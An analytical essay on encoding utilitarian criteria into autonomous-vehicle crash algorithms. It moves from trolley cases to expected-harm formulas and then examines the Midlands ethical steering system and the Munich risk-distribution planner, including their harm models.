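# Programming utilitarian criteria into self-driving cars: what crash algorithms can and cannot take into account

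## From the trolley case to quantities a car can compute

In an autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, software does all the driving, at least within stated conditions, and no human has to stand ready to take over in an emergency. Some collisions will happen however good the software becomes, because people step into the road without looking and a car cannot always stop in time. The crash algorithm is the part of the software that determines what the car does when a collision is likely or unavoidable. Every autonomous vehicle has one, whether or not its programmers had ethics in mind, since even a single instruction to brake hard counts as a crash algorithm and affects who is injured.

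One proposal is that crash algorithms should follow utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right option is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected. In a crash, that usually means the least total harm. To apply this rule, a computer needs numbers for who is present, how likely each collision is, how badly it would hurt each person, and how the injuries add up. Most public discussion has started from the trolley case, in which all these numbers are given.

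### The trolley case

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people are appalled by it. Foot's explanation was that the driver must injure somebody either way, while the judge would injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

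Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gave the case its best-known form, in which a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley. Thomson thought it permissible for the bystander to throw the switch, but not for a surgeon to cut up a healthy visitor to the clinic for organs that would save five patients. She called the puzzle of why these two verdicts differ "the trolley problem".

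Trolley cases work because they rule out every way of avoiding the dilemma. In Thomson's version of the driver's case, the brakes fail, the valley has steep sides, and the man on the side track cannot get off in time. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, applies the same conditions to cars: the vehicle has exactly two possible actions, the consequences of both are known, each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither satisfies all the parties. A standard example is a car that can continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

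### The utilitarian criterion as a formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classic utilitarianism into eleven separate claims. Several of them matter for a programmer. Consequences for everybody count, a benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to another, and what decides is the total. Classic utilitarians also judged an act by its actual consequences, which is no use to a programmer, because those arrive after the crash. A car needs the version that works with expected consequences, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

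$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, H(o)$$

Here *A* is the set of actions open to the car, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the car takes action *a*, and *H*(*o*) is the total harm in that outcome, summed over all the people it affects. The best action, *a*\*, is the one with the smallest result. In the tram case *A* has two members, every probability is one or zero, and *H* is a count of deaths, so the whole expression shrinks to a comparison of five with one. On a road, somebody has to supply:

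- the available actions, including combinations of braking and steering;
- the people present, inside vehicles as well as outside them;
- the probability of each outcome under each action;
- the severity of each person's injuries in each outcome;
- a common scale on which a broken leg, a death and perhaps a dented car can be added up;
- the later effects, from years of disability to the consequences for people who were nowhere near the crash.

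### Where driving software would produce these inputs

In the classical design, a chain of separate programs drives the car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the main ones as perception, prediction, planning and control.

The car's perception system turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. The car would have to use this list to identify the people present. But the entries are vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a vehicle with several people in it is often a single entry, so the software that uses the list may be unable to distinguish a full bus from an empty one.

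Prediction forecasts where each object will move over the next several seconds. Much of *P*(*o* | *a*) would come from these forecasts, since the outcome of a swerve depends on what the cyclist does next. The probability also depends on the chance that perception has mistaken something else for a cyclist and the chance that the road surface will keep the car from following its planned path.

Planning generates trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point, and passes one of them on. Many planners choose the trajectory that scores lowest on a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory one number. The available actions are the trajectories the planner generates, so the formula cannot score an escape route that the planner never generates. Severity would enter the cost function through a harm model, a formula that uses things the car can measure, such as speed, mass and angle,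 to estimate how bad a person's injuries would be. The common scale would take the form of weights, the numbers that set how much each term of the cost function counts against the others. The car's sensors cannot measure these weights, so someone picks them in advance. Utilitarian theory gives that person limited help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, philosophers still dispute how to compare one person's gains and losses with another's.

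Control converts the chosen trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. It also limits the options, because tyres have limited grip and any grip used for turning is unavailable for braking. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of this limit and the limits on what information the car will have. If that holds without exception, the set *A* shrinks to one member, straight-line braking, in exactly the emergencies that people argue about, and the remaining inputs stop mattering. They would still matter before the emergency, for example in deciding how fast the car passes a row of parked cars.

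None of these steps yields an estimate of a crash's later effects. The forecast covers only several seconds, and most of the consequences of a spinal injury come long after that. At best, a programmer can include the expected years of disability in the severity number beforehand. The chain has no place for the effects of a notorious crash on strangers' willingness to ride in such cars.

Developers are also replacing the chain itself with end-to-end systems, in which one neural network takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration commands. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which still requires human supervision in private cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers first train such networks to imitate competent human drivers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the network receives a numerical reward for larger safety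 margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. The finished network contains no explicit value for the probability of hitting the cyclist or for the harm that would result. The utilitarian criterion could enter only indirectly, through the rewards and the choice of training examples.

Sources disagree on how far the change has gone. Nebot and Berrio Perez see a decisive shift by 2024 and 2025, while *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes current software as still predominantly modular, with more and more learned parts inside the modules. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does something in between. According to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a learned model generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo (2026) says it does this because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions. Such a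 layer is a natural place for a constraint, a limit that an option must respect however well it scores otherwise, but ranking two bad trajectories by total harm is a different task.

### Acting on beliefs about the road

Even a perfect cost function would have to work from imperfect information about the street. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) makes this its main objection to thinking about cars in terms of trolleys. In tic-tac-toe, a program can work through the possible moves from a fully known position. On a road, sensors have limited range and resolution, a van hides whatever is behind it, and the scene has changed by the time the computer has processed a reading.

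Roff expects autonomous vehicles to use a mathematical model called the partially observed Markov decision process. The software never has direct access to the true state of the world, *s*, which covers where everyone is and how they are moving. It works from a belief, *b*(*s*), the technical term for a set of probabilities, one for each state the world might be in. Each new reading raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. The belief sums up everything useful in the earlier readings and actions, so the software doesn't need to store them all. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over all future steps, with distant steps counting for less than near ones.

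For the utilitarian formula this means that doubt comes in twice:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, P(o \mid s, a)$$

There is uncertainty both about the current situation and about how an action would turn out in it. Suppose the software assigns a 90% probability to there being a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% probability to her running into the road if she is there, and a 98% probability to the next lane being clear. Staying in the lane then carries a 63% chance of having a person in front of the car, and moving over carries a 2% chance of hitting another vehicle. If the car would hit her whenever she ran out, moving over has the lower expected harm unless the collision with the other vehicle would be more than about thirty times as bad. That comparison depends on how severe each collision would be and on the common scale used to weigh the harms, and better sensors would not settle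 the choice of scale.

Roff also stresses that a driving decision is one of a series. The software selects an action, receives new readings and selects again. Braking early lowers the speed of any eventual impact and allows more time for the pedestrian's intentions to become clearer. Thomson's bystander, by contrast, chooses only once. The fuller model requires more computation, and its problems quickly become too large to solve exactly. Engineers therefore simplify them, but the solution to a simplified problem is not guaranteed to be the best action in the real one.

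The argument does not depend on Roff's 2018 guess about which mathematics would prevail, since an end-to-end network also has only sensor readings to work with. The conclusion that the trolley problem is a mere distraction is harder to accept. Roff remarks that someone who judges acts purely by their consequences faces no dilemma, because comparing the numbers gives the answer. That is true in the tram case, but in a car the utilitarian has an answer in principle and still has to find the numbers.

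### How real crashes differ

Nyholm and Smids (2016) give the fullest comparison of trolley cases and crash algorithms in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. They find differences in how the decision is made, in responsibility and in knowledge. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, from a handful of facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens decide on a crash algorithm long before any crash, and they may consider whatever they think relevant. Trolley cases also leave out who is responsible for the death, which the injured and the courts will want to know after a real collision.

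Nyholm and Smids illustrate the problem of knowledge with a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for an autonomous vehicle with five passengers. The car can stay on course and take the impact, or swerve onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The choice resembles a trolley case, but the outcomes are uncertain. The car's software may recognise the type of truck and have data on its empty weight but not its load. The truck driver may steer back or brake half a second before the impact, and the man on the pavement may jump clear. The passengers' chances depend on their age and health, whether they are wearing seat belts and whether they are sober.

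Even when the number of people at risk stays the same, the utilitarian choice can depend on a forecast of what another driver will do in the next second, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a head-on impact would kill each of the five passengers with a probability of 0.5, while swerving would save all five but kill the pedestrian with a probability of 0.9. If the truck is certain to keep coming, staying on course leads to 2.5 expected deaths and swerving to 0.9, so the utilitarian criterion favours swerving. If there is a two-in-three chance that the truck driver will steer back, staying on course leads to about 0.83 expected deaths, and the criterion favours staying.

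Nyholm and Smids also call reasoning about risks categorically different from reasoning about known facts. Many people would refuse to run down the pedestrian if this were sure to kill him, but might accept a 1% chance of his death to save five passengers. A utilitarian reasons the same way in both cases, counting a 1% risk of death as a hundredth of the harm of a certain death. Anyone who thinks that a certain killing is worse than a hundred separate 1% risks needs a moral consideration that the utilitarian formula does not include.

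### Risk management, and what trolley cases are for

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, proposed that engineers treat the problem as risk management, as agencies already do with floods and nuclear reactors. Risk here is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its magnitude. A reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected loss of one life. To compare different kinds of harm, the analyst converts them into a single unit, for example by using values published by an agency. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30, which makes one death equivalent to roughly 700,000 hours of delay.

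Risk management lets investigators trace the car's calculation after a crash and adjust the values. It also always yields an action. A car under a strict rule against hitting other vehicles might accelerate for a 1% chance of slipping through a gap, when braking would have led to a mild bump. Risk management also covers ordinary driving, where cars make most of their decisions. One Google patent describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, that moves slightly towards the small car, presumably because a collision with it would do less damage. No one is in danger then, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though no one had asked either group.

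Goodall thought the public might well find this unfair, but the formula cannot take that into account, because the total harm is the same however it is distributed. The same problem arises when a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. If the car minimises expected harm, it will hit the rider who took the precaution. Risk management therefore provides a way to calculate a utilitarian criterion but leaves open whether the criterion is right. Researchers in Munich have since written a cost function for the risk to everyone on the road.

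Trolley cases were made for questions like whether the criterion is right, but they "are not a computer programming tool", as Keeling puts it. Foot anticipated the objection about certainty, writing that in real life the death of the man on the track would hardly ever be certain, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. Foot deliberately set this aside to test whether the difference between aiming at a death and merely foreseeing it matters in itself. Keeling defends the method by analogy with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist but is still useful for understanding real gases.

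Keeling's answer to Nyholm and Smids is more exact. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, an agent has a credence in each way the world might be and a utility for each outcome, and picks the action with the highest sum of credence times utility. Uncertainty concerns the credences (*P* in the formula above), while trolley cases bear only on the utilities (*H*), and there is no point in calculating expected utility before settling what utility is. Keeling's test case is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous vehicle could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the rest. Keeling presumes that braking is permissible. If so, something besides total harm matters, and the utilitarian definition of *H* omits it.

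This reply successfully answers the charge that trolley cases are irrelevant, and Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, now holds that comparing them with car crashes is bound to be useful, directly or indirectly. But the reply does not justify copying trolley verdicts into cars, as Keeling concedes, because the software will not be certain even of how many people a collision involves.

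Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, add a reason from machine learning. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One would devote half the training data to unavoidable accidents. The other objects that this would make the car worse at ordinary driving, so it would have more accidents. If the objection is correct, a utilitarian should choose the training that saves the most lives, while regretting that it may produce a car that hits five people instead of one in some very rare situation.

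A utilitarian therefore wants more from a car than a rule for the last second before impact, and every part of what they want depends on inputs that may be missing. A programmed rule is an incomplete criterion if it leaves out considerations that its own moral theory counts as relevant. Which of those considerations can engineers encode in a form the software can compute in time? If some cannot be encoded, is it permissible to put the car on the road?

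## An algorithm that steers towards the least costly collision

The most literal attempt to encode the utilitarian criterion comes from engineers in the English Midlands. Pickering (2020), in *Systems modelling and ethical decision algorithms for autonomous vehicle collisions*, proposed that a car about to crash should use simple physical models to predict the severity of each possible collision, then use an ethical rule to choose what to hit. D'Souza, Burnham and Pickering (2022), in *Modelling and Simulation of an Autonomous Vehicle Ethical Steering Control System (ESCS)*, added a system that takes over once the car detects that it cannot avoid a collision and steers it into the path with the least severe injuries. The complete version, also from 2022, includes a formula for injury severity, so anyone can work out by hand what the car would do.

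The test scene is a trolley case. A car is heading for a rigid barrier, and up to four pedestrians are in the neighbouring lane. The car carries zero, one or two people and starts at 12, 16 or 20 metres per second (27, 36 or 45 mph). It can stay on course and hit the barrier, or steer and hit the pedestrians.

### Predicting the two collisions

For the barrier, the measure of severity is how far the front of the car crumples. The modelled car is a 2010 Toyota Yaris with 0.59 m of crumple zone, and any further crumpling starts to intrude on the passengers' space. Engineers usually calculate this with a finite element simulation, which divides the car's structure into many small pieces and takes far too long to run just before a crash. The designers replaced it with one mass on one spring. If all the car's energy of motion goes into squeezing the spring, the greatest crumpling is

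$$\delta = v\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

where *v* is the impact speed, *m* the mass of the car and *k* the stiffness of its front. The designers fitted *k* to the detailed simulation and got 894,300 newtons per metre. For a 1,247 kg car that hits a wall at 35 mph, the spring model gives 0.584 m, while the detailed simulation gave 0.5625 m and a real crash test 0.562 m. An error of about 4% is good for such a crude model. Each person on board adds an assumed 80 kg to the mass.

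For the pedestrians, the measure of severity is simply the speed at which the car hits them.

### Five fuzzy levels of severity

The system converts metres of crumpling and metres per second to the same five levels, from E (mildest) to A (worst), because the two units can't be compared directly. Each level has a cost per person.

| Level | Crumpling of the car | Speed at which the car hits a pedestrian | Cost per person |
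|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.27 m | 15 mph | 1 |
| D | 0.42 m | 25 mph | 4 |
| C | 0.58 m | 35 mph | 36 |
| B | 0.73 m | 45 mph | 576 |
| A | 0.89 m | 55 mph | 14,400 |

Most collisions fall between two levels, so the designers use fuzzy sets. A fuzzy set, as Fermüller and Noguera explain in *Fuzzy Logic*, gives each thing a degree of membership, typically a number from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. In this system, a collision belongs fully to a level at the value given in the table, and its membership falls in a straight line to zero at the values for the neighbouring levels. A collision with a pedestrian at 17.32 m/s (39 mph) belongs to level C to degree 0.63 and to level B to degree 0.37.

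The 0.37 means that the speed lies 37% of the way from the C value to the B value, not that there is a 37% chance of a level B injury. The fuzzy sets amount to straight lines between five points, which prevent sudden jumps in the cost but contain no information about how uncertain the car's estimates are.

The designers deliberately set level C to match both the point where the crumple zone is nearly used up and a pedestrian impact at 35 mph. This determines how the system weighs harm to passengers against harm to pedestrians. A Yaris that hits a wall at 35 mph crumples by about 0.58 m, which is also level C. So the system rates a passenger in that crash, despite the crumple zone, as at least as badly off as a pedestrian hit by the car at 35 mph. This rating is hard to believe, especially since the model leaves out seat belts and airbags, and it biases every later comparison in the passengers'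 favour.

### From severity to cost

The system numbers the levels from 1 for E to 5 for A, and the cost of a level is the square of that number's factorial. For level B this is (4 × 3 × 2 × 1)², or 576. The total cost of a collision is

$$\eta = N\left(u_l\,(n_l!)^2 + u_h\,(n_h!)^2\right)$$

where *N* is the number of people the collision would hurt, *n*<sub>*l*</sub> and *n*<sub>*h*</sub> are the numbers of the levels just below and just above it, and *u*<sub>*l*</sub> and *u*<sub>*h*</sub> are its degrees of membership in them. The car steers towards the target with the lower cost.

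The designers chose such a steep function to keep the car away from severe collisions. It counts one person at level B the same as sixteen people at level C. A utilitarian should accept that weighting only if the worse injury is sixteen times as bad, and the factorials do not come from injury data. The UK Department for Transport's *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* (2010) found that a pedestrian's risk of death rises between 3.5 and 5.5 times when the impact speed goes from 30 to 40 mph. The system's cost value rises about fifteen times over the same range, from 20 to 306. This departs from minimising total harm, though someone might defend it as giving priority to whoever would be hurt worst.

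### Two passengers against two pedestrians

Suppose the car has two passengers, starts at 20 m/s and has slowed to 17.32 m/s by the time it hits something. There are two pedestrians in the other lane. With its passengers the car weighs 1,407 kg, so the barrier would crumple it by 0.687 m, which is level C to degree 0.2946 and level B to degree 0.7054. The costs are:

$$\eta_{\text{barrier}} = 2\,(0.2946 \times 36 + 0.7054 \times 576) \approx 834$$

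$$\eta_{\text{pedestrians}} = 2\,(0.6255 \times 36 + 0.3745 \times 576) \approx 476$$

By this formula, the car steers into the pedestrians, but the designers published the opposite result. They list the same cost of 476 for the pedestrians but only 390 for the barrier, so their car stays on course. Swapping the barrier's two degrees of membership, so that level C gets 0.7054 and level B gets 0.2946, produces the figure of 390. The published barrier cost for one passenger at this speed has the same swap, while the costs at the lower speeds follow the formula. The swap is presumably a calculation error, but it determines which two people get hurt.

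An error in the inputs can do the same. If the seat sensors mistake a heavy bag for a second passenger, the car will hit the two pedestrians instead of the barrier. With only one real passenger, hitting the barrier has a cost of about 348, compared with 476 for hitting the pedestrians, so the car should have hit the barrier.

A smaller error can still change which target the car hits. The spring model overstated the crumpling by about 4% in the test at 35 mph. If it does so here as well, the true cost of hitting the barrier with two passengers is about 656, not 834. The car would still hit two pedestrians, because they cost only 476. But three pedestrians cost 715, so the car would hit them if it used the uncorrected cost of the barrier and would hit the barrier if it used the true one.

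### The simulated scenarios

For each number of passengers, the designers ran fifteen cases, combining three speeds with zero to four pedestrians. An empty car always hits the barrier, because that collision has zero cost. The table gives the other results, with the formula's values at 20 m/s and the published values in brackets.

| Starting speed | Passengers | Cost of the barrier | Cost per pedestrian | Number of pedestrians the car would hit rather than the barrier |
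|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | none |
| 12 m/s | 2 | 1.81 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 16 m/s | 1 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 1 |
| 16 m/s | 2 | 38.0 | 13.4 | up to 2 |
| 20 m/s | 1 | 348 (264) | 238 | 1 (1) |
| 20 m/s | 2 | 834 (390) | 238 | up to 3 (1) |

In two of the 16 m/s cases, the designers write that the car hits the barrier, although their own costs favour hitting the pedestrians and their totals follow those costs. With two passengers at 20 m/s, the formula would have the car hit three pedestrians to spare two people protected by a crumple zone. Few utilitarians would endorse that, mostly because of the exchange rate at level C.

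For comparison, the designers programmed a one-line rule that they attribute to Immanuel Kant: whatever happens, do not change the originally intended course. Over the fifteen cases with one passenger, costs total 1,096 under the utilitarian rule and 1,406 under the Kantian rule. With two passengers, the totals are 1,531 and 2,150. The designers conclude that the utilitarian approach looks promising.

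The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because a rule that always picks the smaller of two numbers can never produce the larger total. Most of the gap also comes from the cases with no pedestrians, in which the Kantian car drives its passengers into the barrier even though the next lane is empty. When the car carries one passenger, these three cases account for 281 of the gap's 310 points.

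The rule is also not a fair version of Kant's ethics, which concerns the principles people act on and gives no special standing to the lane a car is in. If the pedestrians were in the car's own lane and the barrier were in the next one, a car following the same rule would run them over. The designers note that the rule could injure or kill people if the car started in the other lane. Foot judged cases by duties rather than totals, but she still thought that the tram driver should steer towards the one workman. A serious alternative to the utilitarian criterion would need rules about whom the car may endanger and why.

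### What the system has to be told

The formula needs several facts that the car cannot observe for itself, or can observe only poorly:

- how many people are on board, and what they weigh, since a child is not 80 kg;
- how many pedestrians there are, including any who are hidden behind others;
- whether the barrier is really rigid, because a camera cannot measure stiffness and a hedge would crumple the car much less than concrete;
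- how stiff the front of this particular car is, which the designers know for one model in a head-on crash;
- that a collision has become unavoidable.

In this algorithm, as in the tram case, every outcome has a probability of one or zero. If the car steers left, it hits all the pedestrians at exactly the predicted speed, and nobody jumps clear. Hitting a pedestrian is treated as harmless to the passengers. The algorithm leaves out glancing blows, a second vehicle and anyone standing behind the barrier, as well as who caused the danger and what happens to the injured afterwards.

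The scale's figures for pedestrians rest on little evidence. The designers' table of injuries by speed matches data in *Pedestrians and Their Survivability at Different Impact Speeds*, by Cuerden, Richards and Hill, which covers 108 people hit by the fronts of cars in Britain. Only seven died. Nine were hit at 50 to 60 km/h and four at higher speeds, so the worked example above, at 62 km/h, falls in a group of four people. The share of deaths drops from 13% at 40 to 50 km/h to 11% at 50 to 60 km/h, surely by chance. For about half of the 108, investigators had to estimate the speed without physical evidence such as skid marks.

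More data would help, but Cuerden and colleagues also say that speed alone cannot predict what will happen to a given pedestrian. People have died at 12 km/h and escaped with slight injuries above 40 km/h. Age and the shape of the bonnet also matter, and in their sample the ground caused more head injuries than any single part of the car. A formula based only on speed will therefore be wrong about many individuals even if it is right on average. The spring model is also incomplete because it covers only head-on impacts. The Department for Transport found that belted drivers are much more likely to die in a side impact than in a head-on one with the same change of velocity, and a swerving car could well hit something with its side.

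The swerve may be physically impossible. The system plans it with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel and always went where the wheels pointed. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, point out that this model ignores skidding and can therefore plan paths that a real car cannot follow. They found it valid only while the sideways acceleration stays below half the limit set by the tyres' grip. At 20 m/s on a dry road, that excludes turns with a radius under about 80 m. In the simulation, the front wheels turn by 0.15 radians (just under nine degrees) at that speed. For a car of this length, that means a radius of about 17 m and a sideways force of roughly 2.4 times the car's weight, while ordinary tyres can provide a force about equal to its weight.

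A real Yaris would slide, and nobody could predict what it would hit. Davnall argues for braking in a straight line because of this danger, and the argument applies to dilemmas such as a choice between hitting a barrier and hitting pedestrians. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes".

### What later planners changed

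The algorithm is early work, tested only in simulation with two fixed targets. Its formula needs better injury data and a better way to weigh severity against the number of people before its results mean much. Still, it shows that a program can turn a severity estimate and a head count into a steering command, and its formula is short enough that its faults are easy to find.

Other researchers have changed the harm estimate. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) uses a measure that multiplies each person's change in velocity by a constant for how vulnerable that type of road user is. A pedestrian can therefore count as worse off than a passenger who undergoes the same change in velocity.

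The larger change was to compare trajectories instead of choosing a target. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in the same year as the steering system, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) have the car generate many trajectories and compare the risk each one poses to each road user, using a harm model fitted to crash records. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that learns by trial and error and likewise multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm. Because they include probability, such planners can work in ordinary traffic, when a collision is still unlikely and the car has plenty of grip to avoid it.

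*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk to the car from the risk to everyone else, since the same collision can be minor for one party and fatal for the other. It compares planners on 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway. One planner minimised only the car's own risk, and another minimised the average of the car's risk and that of others. The second planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, so the figures may differ in real traffic. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to wait for a larger gap when they could not.

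## The Munich planner: a cost function for risk to everyone on the road

The steering system from the Midlands takes over only once a crash is unavoidable. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) started from a far more common situation, in which a crash is unlikely but the car's position affects who would be hurt in one. Like the car in the Google patent, a car between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk whenever it moves sideways. Moving toward the cyclist increases the cyclist's risk, while moving toward the truck increases the risk to the car's own passengers. Every position in the lane divides the risk between them, even if no programmer considered it.

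Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, proposed a framework for choosing this division deliberately, and Geisslinger and colleagues followed it in 2023 with a complete planner and open-source code. They feared that manufacturers would otherwise protect passengers by shifting risk onto cyclists and pedestrians. They note that the European Union has acted against such a shift before, when it prohibited bull bars, the metal bars on the front of a car that make collisions worse for pedestrians.

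Only one part of the planner's cost function is utilitarian. The Munich group included the other parts to correct it, because the group agreed with a European Commission expert panel that no single principle distributes risk acceptably.

### From many trajectories to one

The planner generates many trajectories, estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user, discards those that fail certain checks, and assigns a cost to each of the rest. The car starts to follow the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the planner repeats the process at the next time step.

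The probability of a collision comes from a neural network that predicts where every other road user will be at intervals of a tenth of a second. For each moment, the network gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The planner adds up the part of this distribution that overlaps with the space the car would occupy. Multiplying the resulting probability *p* by the estimated harm *H* gives a risk for each moment, and the highest of these values becomes the risk of the whole trajectory *u* for road user *i*:

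$$R_i(u) = \max_t \; p_i(u,t)\, H_i(u,t)$$

The group took the highest value because the moments are not independent. A car that might hit a cyclist after 1.0 seconds or after 1.1 seconds faces one possible collision, and a sum would count it twice. But the highest value doesn't reflect how long a risk lasts, so a trajectory that keeps the cyclist at a 1% risk for three seconds gets the same value as one that does so for an instant.

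The checks sort the trajectories into four validity levels, and only those on the highest level available can be chosen. Some of the checks are standard, such as whether the car can physically follow the path. The new one is a maximum acceptable risk, *R*<sub>max</sub>. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The limit is therefore a constraint, but one with an exit. When every trajectory exceeds it, they all compete, and the planner ignores speed and comfort:

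$$J(u) = \begin{cases} J_{\text{risk}}(u) + J_{\text{mobility}}(u) + J_{\text{comfort}}(u) & \text{if a valid trajectory exists} \\ J_{\text{risk}}(u) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues give no value for *R*<sub>max</sub>, which they regard as a question for society. A follow-up paper, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues, 2023), looks for a starting point in the risks of other forms of transport and finds in simulation that lower limits can reduce risk.

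Below the limit, the planner trades risk against speed. A small increase in the cyclist's risk is acceptable if it saves enough time, and the weights determine how much is enough. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation on the same planner, Geisslinger (2024) reports that the simulations used weights for risk, speed and lane position that had made the car drive reasonably in experiments with a baseline planner. These weights imply how much danger to a cyclist a minute of delay is worth, although nobody had considered that question when setting them.

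### The harm model

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how abruptly a collision would change a road user's velocity. If road users 1 and 2 collide, the change for the first is

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\sqrt{v_1^2 - 2\,v_1 v_2 \cos\alpha + v_2^2}$$

where *m* stands for mass, *v* for speed and *α* for the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two come together, and the fraction gives the larger share of it to the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 9 m/s, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 8.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s.

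A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, converts this change into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The group fitted the coefficients to a US government database of crash reports, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The same change in velocity gives a higher harm value for unprotected people. The coefficient *c*<sub>area</sub> adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), which reuses the model, lists 4.457 for *c*<sub>0</sub>, 0.177 for *c*<sub>1</sub>, and adjustments of 0.244 for side impacts and −0.431 for rear impacts. Without any adjustment, a change of 10 m/s gives a harm of 0.06 and a change of 20 m/s gives 0.29. A side impact raises the 20 m/s figure to 0.34.

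*H* is the probability that a person in such a collision suffers an injury of at least grade three, or "serious", on the six-grade scale that accident researchers use. A value of 1 therefore means that a serious injury is certain, though it need not be fatal. If two crashes each carry a 30% chance of at least a serious injury, the model rates them the same, even if the injury would probably be a broken thigh in one and death in the other. Geisslinger and colleagues intended this, because they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But a planner has to compare such crashes anyway, and few utilitarians would accept ranking them as equally bad.

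The model also leaves out property damage, as well as personal characteristics such as age and sex, which German guidelines bar from such decisions. It doesn't account for how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit, or whether they wear seat belts, because the car lacks this information.

The model surely puts the risk of serious injury far too high for people in a car that hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the kind of collision the planner was built for. With the coefficients above, a collision that doesn't change a vehicle's velocity still has a harm of 0.011. Geisslinger doesn't consider this a problem, since two objects with no difference in speed will not collide. But a car that hits a cyclist barely slows down. In the example above, its velocity changes by 0.5 m/s, and the model gives the people inside a more than 1% chance of serious injury. As a result, the planner gives the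 passengers slightly too much weight in every possible collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

### Total risk and equality

Since *H* is the probability of a serious injury in a collision, *R* is the overall probability that a road user will suffer one. The first term of the risk cost, which the group calls the Bayes principle, averages this over the *n* road users the car has detected, including itself:

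$$J_B(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(u)$$

This is the utilitarian term, because the trajectory with the lowest average risk has the lowest expected number of seriously injured road users. But the car counts a bus as one road user, however many people are aboard, so a trajectory with a risk of 0.010 to a bus scores better than one with a risk of 0.011 to a motorcyclist. If each of forty bus passengers faces the 0.010 risk, choosing that trajectory means 0.4 expected serious injuries instead of 0.011. A classic utilitarian would call this a plain mistake, and it can arise outside rare emergencies.

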